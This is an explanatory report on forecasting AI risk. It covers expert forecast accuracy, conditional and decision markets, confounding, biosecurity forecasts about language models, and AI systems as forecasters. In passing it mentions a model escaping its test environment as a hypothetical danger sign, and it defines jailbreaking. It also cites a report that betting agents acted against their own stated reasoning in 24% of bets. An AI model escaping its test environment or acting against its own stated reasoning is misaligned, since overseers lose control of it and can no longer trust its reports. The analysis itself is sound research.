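| Borders | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Longer-range forecasts were less accurate, but people could still distinguish likely from unlikely changes 25 years ahead. On average, the nuclear experts gave a 72% chance to countries that did declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not, while generalists gave 52% and 13%. Experts on borders did no better than generalists over any time horizon.

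Only 13 people took part in the study in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. The nuclear results depend on three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. India had already exploded a nuclear device in 1974, so the question there was when it would openly build weapons. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, which they admit gave forecasters an unusually good chance of success.

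AI is much harder to forecast over 25 years than nuclear proliferation. Decades of experience had shown experts which questions helped them judge whether a country might build a bomb, such as whether it had an active weapons programme, which enemies it feared and whether allies or sanctions might stop it. Nobody has comparable experience with superhuman AI, and AI systems have changed far more in the past five years than the list of nuclear powers did in 25. The border experts' results also show that knowledge of a subject does not always improve long-range forecasts.

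The study supports one check that an institution can make without waiting. If the chance of an event is f in each period and the periods are independent, the chance over T periods is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ. A 1% annual risk becomes 63% over a century. The nuclear experts, who were the most accurate group, also came closest to this rule when they extended their five-year forecasts to 10 and 25 years. Most people raised their estimates too little. The check is less decisive for AI because few forecasters expect the risk to stay constant, but someone who gives nearly the same probability by 2035 and by 2060 should be able to explain why the danger would end.

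Forecasts of nuclear war show a more serious problem with trusting a good record. In 1997 the nuclear experts put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years at 11%, compared with 18% for the other participants. No one did, so the experts scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the experts' average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Until a disaster happens, the people who consider it least likely have the best scores, even if they don't understand the danger.

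Superforecasters earned their reputations in a 2011–2015 tournament that, according to *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022), mostly used events that experts thought had between a 10% and a 90% chance of happening. The paper was a reply to Nassim Taleb, a writer on extreme risks, and his co-authors, who had dismissed the tournament research as useless for rare disasters. Tetlock and his co-authors accept that the benefits of selecting and training forecasters probably shrink towards zero as events become rarer, but say no one had tested how rare events must be before this happens.

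By their rough figures, an alarm threshold that catches half of all events would lead superforecasters to raise a false alarm in 16% of the cases where nothing happens, and ordinary forecasters in 31%. If the event happens 30% of the time, about 57% of the superforecasters' alarms would be correct, compared with 41% for ordinary forecasters. If it happens once in a thousand cases, superforecasters would raise about 320 false alarms for each correct one, and ordinary forecasters about 620. Raising the threshold would remove many false alarms but miss more disasters.

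Tetlock and colleagues respond that governments cannot prepare for every imaginable disaster and have to judge which ones are likely enough to deserve money. Better short-term forecasts can help by showing whether warning signs are becoming more common. An AI regulator could ask people with good forecasting records to predict next year's security breaches or failed safety tests. But it has little reason to give extra weight to their forecasts of extinction by 2100, particularly since forecasters' accuracy in the XPT was almost unrelated to their views on long-term risk.

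## Conditional forecasts and decision markets

A government considering a restriction on AI models needs two conditional forecasts, one for if it adopts the restriction and one for if it doesn't. Markets and surveys can both produce these forecasts, but the difference between them can be a very poor guide to what the restriction would achieve.

### Bets that count only if the policy goes ahead

Suppose a government may restrict the release of the most capable AI models by the end of 2027. An exchange lists a contract that pays $1 if a serious AI incident happens in 2028, and refunds all trades if the government doesn't adopt the restriction. Traders can win or lose money only if the government adopts it, so a price of 8 cents implies an 8% chance of an incident given the restriction. A second market, which refunds trades if the government does adopt the restriction, gives the chance without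 it.

*Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson 2007) describes a way to run a conditional market without refunds. Traders swap contracts that pay $1 if the restriction and an incident both happen for contracts that pay $1 if the restriction happens. If one contract of the first type trades for 0.08 of the second, traders estimate an 8% chance of an incident if the restriction happens. The same method works for quantities, such as a party's share of the vote. In 1996, prices in the Iowa Electronic Markets could be combined this way to estimate how each possible Republican nominee would do against Bill Clinton. Traders always expected at least one other candidate to do better than Bob Dole, the eventual nominee.

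Refunds make these markets less attractive to traders. If the government has a 31% chance of adopting the restriction, research into its effects earns a trader nothing 69% of the time, and the exchange holds her money in the meantime.

### Choosing policy by market price

Hanson proposed "futarchy", a form of government in which voters would choose the goals and markets would choose the policies. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, perhaps national income adjusted for lifespan, leisure and the state of the environment. For each proposed law, traders would bet on future welfare if the law passed and if it did not. Under the basic rule in *Futarchy*, a proposal becomes law if market estimates of expected welfare are clearly higher with it than without it.

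He argues that democracies often adopt policies that some people know are bad. A market pays those people to reveal what they know and takes money from people who are wrong.

Hanson suggests that smaller organisations try the method first. A company could decide whether to dismiss its chief executive by comparing its share price in two markets. One, the dismissal market, would refund trades if the executive stayed, and the other would refund them if the executive left. To avoid acting on a small or brief difference, the company might require the highest bid in the dismissal market to exceed the lowest asking price in the other for 90% of the last week of a quarter. A central bank could run three markets each week, on the effects of raising interest rates, lowering them and leaving them unchanged. Hanson presents the idea as an engineering project, worth testing even with a 5% chance of success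 if the payoff would be 30 times the cost.

AI policy would be a difficult place to start using decision markets. Traders could bet on how a law would affect national income or the number of cyberattacks, but they would ignore futures in which humanity dies out, because no one could collect their winnings. They would do so however much weight legislators gave extinction in the welfare measure. A law that slightly slowed economic growth and greatly reduced the risk of extinction would therefore look like a mistake.

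### Why a conditional price differs from a policy's effect

Even a market with perfectly accurate prices can mislead a government about an ordinary policy. Suppose there is a 30% chance that signs of danger, such as a model repeatedly escaping its test environment, appear before the end of 2027. The government has an 80% chance of restricting AI if the signs appear and a 10% chance if they do not. Without a restriction, the chance of a serious incident is 20% if the signs appear and 2% if they do not. A restriction halves the risk in both cases.

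The table shows what happens on average across 1,000 possible futures.

| | Government restricts AI | Government does not |
|---|---|---|
| Futures with danger signs | 240 | 60 |
| Futures without danger signs | 70 | 630 |
| Serious incidents | 24.7 | 24.6 |
| Share of futures with an incident | 8.0% | 3.6% |

Well-informed traders would therefore price an incident at about 8.0 cents in the market conditional on a restriction and 3.6 cents in the market conditional on no restriction. Yet the restriction halves the risk, from 7.4% to 3.7%. There would be 37 incidents if the government imposed it in all 1,000 futures (10% of 300 plus 1% of 700), compared with 74 if the government never imposed it. An official who compared the prices would wrongly conclude that the restriction more than doubles the risk.

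The prices correctly estimate the chance of an incident in futures where a restriction happens, which statisticians write as P(incident | restriction). A government choosing a policy usually wants the chance of an incident if someone imposes the restriction whatever else is going on, written as P(incident | do(restriction)). The two differ because most futures with a restriction also contain danger signs, which are usually what persuades the government to act. Statisticians call this confounding, where a common cause affects both the policy and the outcome.

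Medical researchers often face the same problem of confounding. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, notes that people with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin reduces the risk of death only a little. The 2015 post *Prediction Markets are Confounded* makes the same point about futarchy, using a hypothetical market on a nuclear attack. Whether Kim Jong-un still leads North Korea affects both who wins the American presidency and whether an attack happens, so the price conditional on a candidate's victory does not measure the effect of electing her.

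Confounding can also make a policy look better than it is. AI companies that volunteer for outside audits are probably more careful in other ways too. A market would correctly predict fewer accidents at audited companies even if the audits achieved nothing.

A contract on a decision in 2027 and incidents in 2028 avoids one source of error. If it also covered incidents in 2027, an incident might cause the restriction, which would raise the conditional price further. This timing doesn't remove the effect of danger signs that come before both the decision and the incidents. The decision can also reveal what officials know. If a government suddenly restricted AI, traders might infer that officials had seen alarming classified tests and raise their estimates of the danger.

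### Using what people know when they decide

In the example, the error disappears if traders know, before they trade, whether the danger signs have appeared. If they have, the prices are 10 cents with a restriction and 20 cents without. If they have not, the prices are 1 cent and 2 cents. Either pair correctly shows that the restriction halves the risk.

Hanson's defence in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* is that the bias arises only when traders set the prices, new information then arrives, and the decision-maker acts on it. To prevent this, he would let people with inside information trade and would announce the time of the decision only shortly beforehand. If nobody knows when the decision will come, he would hold a new market before each possible date and include "wait" among the options.

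These conditions are hard to meet for AI. Much of the relevant evidence comes from tests inside AI companies or classified government work, and few governments would let officials bet on secret findings. Governments could publish the findings before the market closes, but some of the findings would help attackers. Hanson's method also relies on the last prices before a decision. Prices from a year earlier, when a regulator still has time to prepare, could still be badly biased.

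An alternative is to ask for a separate forecast in each situation. In the example there are four, with and without danger signs and with and without a restriction. Weighting the answers by the 30% chance of danger signs gives the true effect:

With restriction: (0.3 × 10%) + (0.7 × 1%) = 3.7%

Without restriction: (0.3 × 20%) + (0.7 × 2%) = 7.4%

This works well if one factor explains most of the problem. But signs of danger without a restriction occur in only 6% of futures, so a market on that case would refund its traders 94% of the time. Ten yes-or-no factors would produce 1,024 combinations. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI forecasters could answer that many questions cheaply, and says at least one company tries something similar, though no studies show how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing the approach in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can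 reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the results. They can't do that with a real government's decisions. Splitting forecasts by factor also can't correct for a factor that nobody thought to include.

### Random decisions and direct questions

Randomisation removes confounding without anyone having to list the causes. Suppose the government announces that it will decide by coin toss with 5% probability, and the exchange refunds all bets unless the coin is tossed. Danger signs are then equally common with and without a restriction, so the prices would be 3.7 and 7.4 cents. The government could use these prices to decide in the other 95% of cases.

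However, each of the two markets would count only 2.5% of the time. To give traders the same expected reward as an ordinary market, a sponsor would need stakes 40 times as large. A sponsor running many such markets could reduce the burden by letting traders use the same money in all of them, since most would end in refunds.

A government is unlikely to decide at random whether to halt AI development, but it could randomise smaller decisions. For example, an agency that needs three years to inspect every large AI developer could draw lots to decide which to inspect first. Forecasters could then estimate each company's chance of a security breach next year with and without an early inspection. After a year, the agency could compare breaches at the companies it had inspected with breaches at those it had not. The forecasts would still help it choose a policy before those results came in and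 judge harms too rare to appear in a small trial.

An institution can also ask forecasters directly what would happen if the government imposed a restriction regardless of the danger signs. This is the right question, but nobody can fully score the answers, because only the result of the choice actually made can be observed. Reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for matching another group's median, could still reward careful answers, but both groups might be wrong.

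### When traders' prices make the decision

Confounding would remain even if the government promised to follow the market. Danger signs could then influence officials only through the price, but traders' own information would become a source of bias, as Dynomight shows with an example involving two coins.

Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. For each coin, traders can buy contracts that pay $1 if it lands heads. When the market closes, the organiser tosses the coin with the higher price and refunds all bets on the other. Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, so a good decision market should favour it.

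Now suppose traders will learn the truth about coin B the day before the market closes. A trader who pays 80 cents for a contract on B makes 20 cents if it always lands heads, because its price will rise and the organiser will toss it. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and she will get her money back. She can't lose, so B is worth more to her than A. Bolton Bailey, a reader of Dynomight's work, ran this experiment with real traders. According to Hanson, they bid B far above A before the announcement. By the close, after everyone knew which type of coin B was, the better coin had the higher price.

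Dynomight then proposed a harder version, in which the market might close before anyone learns the truth. Each day there is a one-in-30 chance that it closes immediately and an equal chance that the organiser reveals the nature of coin B. Suppose B has the higher price, U, until then. Half the time the market closes first, and a contract on B is worth 59 cents on average. Half the time the truth comes out first, and the buyer has a 59% chance of receiving $1 and a 41% chance of a refund. A fair price is therefore

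U = (0.5 × 0.59) + 0.5 × (0.59 + 0.41U)

which gives about 74 cents. If the market closed early, the organiser would toss B, the worse coin. It would do so even if coin A landed heads 70% of the time.

Coin B resembles a policy whose effects are very uncertain but may soon become clearer. A new licensing system for AI models might work very well or fail completely, while a requirement to report accidents has modest and predictable benefits. If traders expect a pilot study of licensing before the decision, they will overpay for contracts that reward its success, because the refund after a failed pilot partly protects them from losses.

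Changing the payouts can't solve the problem. A trader whose bet is refunded gets the same amount back whatever would have happened under the rejected policy. So two traders may agree about the cases where the policy goes ahead, disagree completely about the cases where it is rejected, and still bid the same price. No one can tell from that price which trader's overall estimate is right.

One reader objected that the bias should shrink when an option is close to winning, because buyers then risk having their bets go ahead. That is a good reason to distrust the prices of unlikely options more than the price of the leading one. But the 74-cent price already reflects that risk, and the market still favours the wrong coin.

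Hanson accepts that both of Dynomight's versions produce large errors, and says organisers should avoid them by letting traders decide again at each step. When Dynomight asked whether prices generally converge on causal effects, Hanson replied that they converge on the estimate that wins bets, and that this is the estimate to use in decisions. Their main disagreement is therefore a practical one about how often an institution can stop important information from arriving between the price and the decision. A board choosing between two chief executives might manage this, but it would be much harder for a government watching several AI companies release new models every month.

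### Making experts honest about rejected options

A separate problem arises if forecasters want to be paid for their forecasts. Chen, Kash and colleagues explain it in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* with the example of a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The current forecasts are 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B, but an expert believes the true figures are 70% and 80%.

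If she reports this honestly, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing, since she has not improved the forecast for B and nobody can score the forecast for A. If she instead raises A to 70% and lowers B to 69%, the manager hires A and she gets paid for improving that forecast. Under the logarithmic market scoring rule with b at 100, she expects to earn $2.16. She loses nothing on her false forecast for B, because B is not hired and so nobody can score it.

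Chen and colleagues credit Tuomas Sandholm and Abraham Othman with the first formal analysis, in 2010. Sandholm and Othman showed that if several experts forecast in turn and the decision-maker always picks the option that looks best, no scoring rule can make honest reporting each expert's best choice. With a single expert, a decision-maker can at least learn which option that expert thinks is best.

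Chen and colleagues' solution is to give every option some chance of selection and pay more for forecasts about unlikely choices. If the decision-maker chooses option a with probability dₐ and an ordinary scoring rule would pay s, the expert receives s/dₐ. The expected payment is

dₐ × (s/dₐ) = s

so the chance of selection cancels out. The expert earns as much on average as if the manager could try every option and score every forecast.

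Suppose the manager hires the leading candidate with probability 95% and the other with probability 5%. The expert now expects $2.16 for improving the forecast for A whether or not A leads, because a 5% chance of selection comes with a payment 20 times as large. If she lies about B by pushing its forecast from 80% to 69%, she expects to lose $3.07 on that forecast, so she does best by reporting what she believes about both.

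Chen and colleagues prove that every option must have some chance of being selected. If an option had no chance, an expert could say anything about it without affecting her pay. Their result covers payment for one forecast at a time, so it doesn't rule out an expert misleading other traders early and profiting from their mistakes later.

### Why few governments could accept the lottery

The lower the chance of choosing a bad option, the larger the possible payout. In the subsidised market described earlier, a specialist expects to earn $500 and the agency can lose at most about $4,200 on a yes-or-no question. If the agency gives an unpopular policy a 1% chance of being chosen, it could owe 100 times as much, or about $420,000. At 0.1%, it could owe $4.2 million. Its average payment would stay the same, but *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) lists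 the variable rewards and large worst-case losses among the main obstacles to using the method. Forecasters could also face larger losses and might have to deposit the money in advance.

Chen and colleagues suggest working backwards from a budget. If an agency has $100,000 and could ordinarily owe at most $4,200 for each option, it would divide $4,200 by $100,000 and give each option at least a 4.2% chance of being chosen. It could assign the remaining probability to the option it preferred. With 24 or more such options, it could not afford the market. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) develops a version that lets people trade contracts instead of submitting scored forecasts, but it still uses a random decision rule.

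Credibility is a bigger obstacle than money. If an agency used this system to decide whether a company may release an AI model, it would have to allow the release 4.2% of the time even if every forecaster expected a disaster. Chen and colleagues call a similar commitment by the manager in their example "simply not credible". Officials would be under great pressure to ignore the lottery when it selected a dangerous option. If forecasters expected officials to ignore it, they would again have no reason to be honest about options they thought the agency would never try.

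The method could work for choices with small, reversible consequences, such as which of two incident-reporting forms companies should use. But an agency could often just test both forms. A decision market is most attractive when the stakes are high and experiments are impossible, but a lottery is also hardest to defend in those cases.

### People with an interest in the decision

Chen and colleagues also assume that experts care only about their payments from the market, but AI companies, investors and campaigners care about the policy itself. A developer that wants to prevent a restriction can bet heavily that an incident will follow it, which makes the policy look harmful. If the government then rejects the restriction, the exchange refunds the bets.

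In an ordinary market, a developer that distorts the price usually loses money to better-informed traders. In a decision market, if the distortion persuades the government not to adopt a restriction, the developer gets its money back and the people who traded against it earn nothing. One of Dynomight's readers thought a rich enough manipulator could therefore keep winning. The developer would, however, lose its bets if the government adopted the restriction anyway. Rules like Hanson's for chief executives, which require insiders to identify themselves, would help others recognise the developer's trades.

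Cryptocurrency organisations face a similar problem when they use futarchy to judge proposals by their expected effect on a token's price. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways a proposer can raise the token's price in the market that assumes approval, without adding matching value for its holders. Its suggested defences require people to review proposals before they reach the market. In a government, these reviewers would have considerable power over policy.

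Field evidence from public policy is limited. The Iowa prices were only advice, and the Republicans nominated Dole, so nobody learned whether another candidate would have done better. The prices may also have been confounded, because the events that would have led the party to choose someone else could also have changed its chances of winning. Hanson helped design the Policy Analysis Market, which would have estimated trends in the Middle East conditional on American policy. It was cancelled in July 2003 after critics labelled it "terrorism futures".

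### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

Surveys avoid many of these incentive problems because they don't pay people according to which policy a government chooses. In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely human actions were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how that probability would change under various assumptions about large language models (LLMs) and safeguards. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's answers.

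| Assumption | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards on models included measures against "jailbreaking", in which users trick a model into ignoring its safety rules, and a requirement to keep the most advanced models proprietary. The other safeguard was a law requiring companies that make DNA and similar molecules to check their customers and orders. The generalist forecasters and the experts gave similar answers about AI capabilities.

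If the estimates are right and the safeguards cause the difference, the safeguards would lower the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points. With at least 100,000 deaths in each epidemic, that would prevent an average of at least 850 deaths a year. The 0.4% figure covers the whole package, so a government can't use it to justify one part alone. A ban on openly releasing advanced models would burden researchers and small companies much more than a duty to check DNA orders would.

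An official can use the virology result differently, as a warning sign, because nobody chooses whether AI passes the test. The near-term events in conditional trees and LEAP's scenarios of slow and rapid progress can be used in much the same way. Confounding is less of a problem for this use. If AI passes the test partly because the whole field is advancing quickly, the forecast should include the other dangers of rapid progress. But the increase from 0.3% to 1.5% doesn't show how much risk a company would remove by making its model worse at this one test.

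For the safeguards, the study held one important factor constant by telling participants to assume that AI had already given non-experts the ability to make influenza, but other factors could still differ. For example, a government might require companies to check DNA orders because it had discovered a planned attack, and participants may or may not have allowed for this. The question would be clearer if participants were told to assume that the government adopted the rule for reasons unrelated to any new threat.

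Most participants thought AI would match the virologists only after 2030. In April 2025, a few months after the survey, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already did. AI had probably also passed another of the study's tests, which used long questions about creating biological threats. A forecaster who accepted both the unconditional estimate of 0.3% and the conditional estimate of 1.5% could have given a pass on the virology test at most a 20% chance (0.3% divided by 1.5%), so the unconditional estimate was out of date by the time the results appeared.

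The experts would not necessarily now put the risk at 1.5%. Some might have concluded that the test was easier than they had thought, or that answering questions about laboratory work is very different from doing it. Later evidence made such doubts more reasonable. In mid-2025, a group called Active Site ran a randomised trial to test whether access to LLMs improved people's laboratory skills. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their estimates also converged after they had seen both the results and each other's forecasts.

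The forecasters added that the chance of an outbreak would double if a future trial found that LLMs made people five times as successful. Experts in the earlier study had linked the virology test to a larger, fivefold increase, although practical laboratory success seems more directly relevant to making a weapon. The two answers need not conflict, since the groups and starting estimates may have differed, but they are a reason to treat the size of any such increase as uncertain.

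### The Metaculus workshop on AI policy

In spring 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute tried to forecast the effects of AI policies more directly. According to Metaculus, a two-day workshop brought together about 20 people, including AI researchers, policy experts and some of the site's paid forecasters. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how suddenly AI advanced and whether companies and countries cooperated. Experts named developments that would make each scenario more likely. The organisers and experts then chose government policies and company actions that might affect the 20 or so most important developments, and wrote forecasting questions about them.

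One question was about policies on AI hardware, such as advanced chips. Participants forecast whether more than ten organisations would be at the forefront of AI in 2030, meaning that each had trained a model with at least a tenth of the computing power used to train the first transformative AI system. The two median forecasts were 51% and 68%, and the lower one was presumably for a world with the hardware policies. A 17-percentage-point difference would matter to a government that wanted fewer companies to supervise, but the government would still have to decide whether fewer was safer, since concentrating advanced AI in a few companies has its own dangers.

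Only five or six people answered each question on average, so one participant changing their forecast could move the median a long way. Metaculus said the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience" and should not be treated as fully authoritative. The workshop was better suited to finding policies worth studying than to measuring their effects.

One of its scenarios also shows how easily confounding arises in discussions of AI policy. Participants imagined terrorists using an AI system to blackmail politicians in several countries. The public outcry leads governments to agree on a pause, and the United States promotes a treaty banning very large training runs. If forecasters had this story in mind, their estimate of AI risk given a treaty would include a world where terrorists had already used AI successfully. To learn what a treaty would achieve, an organiser should describe the situation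 on the day governments decide, including whether any such attack has happened, and ask forecasters to estimate the risk from that day onward with and without the treaty.

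## AI systems as forecasters

Only five or six people answered each question in the Metaculus workshop on AI policy. An AI forecaster is a language model with search tools and a fixed research procedure. It can give probabilities for hundreds of such questions in a day. By late 2026 the best systems were about as accurate as strong human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. There is much less evidence that these systems can predict the effect of an AI policy or the chance of a catastrophe.

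### How an AI forecaster works

Suppose an agency asks an AI system for the chance that a government will block the initial release of an AI model by the end of 2028. A typical system first splits this into smaller questions, such as which governments have the legal power to block a release. It searches for news and documents on each, discards irrelevant or outdated pages, and looks for a base rate, such as how often governments have kept comparable products off the market. It then makes several forecasts, often with models from different companies, and combines them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a system from Cassi AI that takes similar steps and has a language model examine the other models' reasoning and set the final probability.

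Many systems also recalibrate the result using their record on past questions. If p is the combined forecast and p′ the corrected one, a common formula is

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = a + b ln(p/(1 − p))

The correction multiplies a forecast's log odds by b and then adds a. The designer chooses the values of a and b that would have given the best scores on past questions. With a at 0 and b at 1.2, a forecast of 12% becomes 8%. A value of b above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50%, like extremising, while a raises or lowers all of them. The correction can make forecasts worse on an unfamiliar subject. For example, if dramatic events rarely happened in the past questions, it could lower forecasts of AI progress that were already too low.

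Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives an example from FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, on whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes and $8 to produce a probability of 7%, citing 212 sources. Its reasons included that more than 200 viruses cause colds, few people would keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness, and nobody measures colds across the whole population. A system from a rival company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how she read the wording. The three answers could agree because they are right or because they rest on the same published evidence, and nobody will know which until 2040.

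A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. At $8 per AI forecast, an agency could update 40 forecasts every week for a year for about $16,600. For about $8,200, it could also ask about all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no factors, which are too many for a human panel to answer.

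The newsletter Telling the Future (2026), whose author forecasts professionally and works with Preseen, calls this capacity for research the main advantage of AI forecasters. For one tournament question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. The newsletter also reports that these systems can't open some web pages, sometimes misapply the rules of probability, and can be too confident in their reasoning. People still have to write clear resolution criteria and check the sources. An official who receives 1,000 forecasts in a morning can't read 212 sources for each, so an error could easily go unnoticed.

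### Bots against professional forecasters

The fairest test gives people and AI systems the same questions before anyone knows the answers. Metaculus has run such tests since 2024, in a series it now calls FutureEval. Metaculus compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their forecasting records. The score works like the Peer score, so zero means the teams were equally accurate and a negative number means the Pros did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the full series.

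| Tournament | Bots' score against Pros | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Under the Peer formula, the score of −20.0 means that the Pros typically assigned about 22% more probability to the actual outcome than the bots did. The summer result's p-value of 0.935 implies a 95% range of roughly −6.5 to +6, which runs from the Pros assigning about 7% more probability to the outcome to the bots assigning about 6% more. Either team could still be slightly better, but a gap like the one in 2025 would be very hard to reconcile with this result.

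Individual Pros still did better than individual bots. Four Pros beat every bot in the summer tournament, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. With 274 bots competing, luck should have put a few at the top if the best bots were as good as the Pros. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the choice of bots also matters a great deal. An institution that buys AI forecasts has to identify the good systems before its questions resolve.

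These results came sooner than a simple reading of Metaculus's projection would suggest. When Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval in February, it projected that AI would overtake the Pros by mid-2027, but this was for ordinary models that all receive the same prompt. Metaculus has also estimated that a good research procedure helps about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying model, which would bring the date for specialised systems forward to about autumn 2026.

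The questions were short-term. Metaculus reports that in the spring, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions that resolved between January and May. The near-tie is good evidence of how the two teams compare at forecasting next quarter's events, but it doesn't show how either would do on questions that stay open for ten years.

### ForecastBench and its 2024 baseline

FRI's own test, ForecastBench, supports a similar conclusion, but its comparison with people is less direct. Half of its questions are "dataset" ones, which a program generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The rest are "market" questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026 FRI announced that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market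 questions, which are harder to answer by looking up data.

"Statistically indistinguishable" means that FRI could not rule out equal accuracy. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. A p-value of 0.15 corresponds to an observed gap of about one standard error, the typical size of a gap that arises by chance. The true gap could be zero or as large as three standard errors. With very few questions, almost any two forecasters would be statistically indistinguishable. To show that AI had matched the superforecasters, FRI would need to decide how small a difference is unimportant and then show that the true difference is very probably smaller than that. FRI says the results fit parity better than AI being ahead.

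Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that FRI is comparing ever-improving AI with a "frozen" human baseline, because FRI last collected superforecasts for the test in 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are essential to their usual method.

AI systems now answer different questions from those the superforecasters answered, so FRI adjusts the scores for difficulty. Suppose superforecasters averaged a Brier score of 0.08 in 2024 and a new system averages 0.10 in 2026. The two are equally accurate if the new questions are harder by 0.02, but the superforecasters are still ahead if the difference is only 0.01. FRI acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

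Another objection is that, with enough attempts, some AI system will outrank the superforecasters by luck. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one superforecaster notes that several new AI systems enter every two weeks. If 20 systems were each one standard error worse than the superforecasters and their luck were independent, there would be a 97% chance that at least one ranked higher. But in FRI's preliminary results for July, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions. Luck is a less convincing explanation for 17 systems than for one, even though several came from the same companies.

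Good Judgment also suspects that some systems copy market prices. An earlier FRI analysis found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI forecaster did as well as the market, partly by relying on trackers of market expectations. It adds that superforecasters beat both in September 2025 by being certain of a rate cut when the market put the chance in the low 90s. That is weak evidence because a correct forecast of 92% has a Brier score of only 0.006. The concern about copying matters more for AI risk, because a system that repeats market prices would be of little use on questions that have no market, and most questions about AI catastrophe have none.

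Good Judgment has a commercial reason to defend human forecasters. It also cited the Pros' large lead in Metaculus's tournaments, which had almost disappeared by the time Metaculus published its 2026 results. But Good Judgment's main request, a new contest with teams that can update their forecasts, is reasonable. FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had apparently not published the results by early December.

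### Tournament wins and trading profits

AI forecasters also did well in the 2026 Metaculus Cup, which anyone can enter. In spring, people took the first two places and Preseen's system came third. In July, Metaculus members gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer contest. On 5 September a bot won it, and other bots came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot and says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat four companies that had together raised more than $15 million.

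Each cup has only about 50 questions, so luck strongly affects the ranking. Preseen's system came third in the spring but was in about 40th place midway through the summer contest. The human entrants are also not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future compares these placings to "exhibition results". The placings show that AI can compete with good forecasters, but the contests against the Pros are a better measure of how it compares with the best.

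The most dramatic claims come from companies that trade on their own forecasts. FutureSearch reports that it gained 6% on $100,000 invested on Kalshi between June and September. One of Preseen's developers reportedly turned $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months. Someone making fair bets with no edge would have at most a one-in-55,000 chance of multiplying their money that much. Luck would therefore be an unlikely explanation for a trader chosen at random, but this one became known because his return was among the best in Kalshi's history. Developers whose bots lost money have less reason to publicise their results.

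Even real profits would not show that AI makes better forecasts than people, because a program can make money by searching hundreds of small markets every week for prices that no person has had time to correct. The developer told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't repeat the result, because his system had already taken most of the easy profits.

Profits also depend on how a system bets. Stair AI (2026), a company that sells tools for auditing AI agents, had 56 of them bet on the football World Cup through Polymarket. It reports that 68% of the agents would have finished with more money if they had sized their bets according to their own stated probabilities, and that in 24% of bets, they went against the outcome their reasoning most supported. An agency that lets an AI system act on its own forecasts should therefore check its actions separately from its forecasts.

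### Predicting the effects of a policy

AI systems that do well on ordinary questions may not do as well on the conditional questions that matter for policy. When FRI tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, FRI researchers told Astral Codex Ten that they thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions but expected it to improve gradually. They were working on a better test and expected results within a few months.

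A good conditional forecast can still give the wrong idea of a policy's effect, because the reasons for adopting the policy may also affect the outcome. FRI's experiments with saved games of Freeciv test whether AI systems can distinguish such a forecast from the policy's effect.

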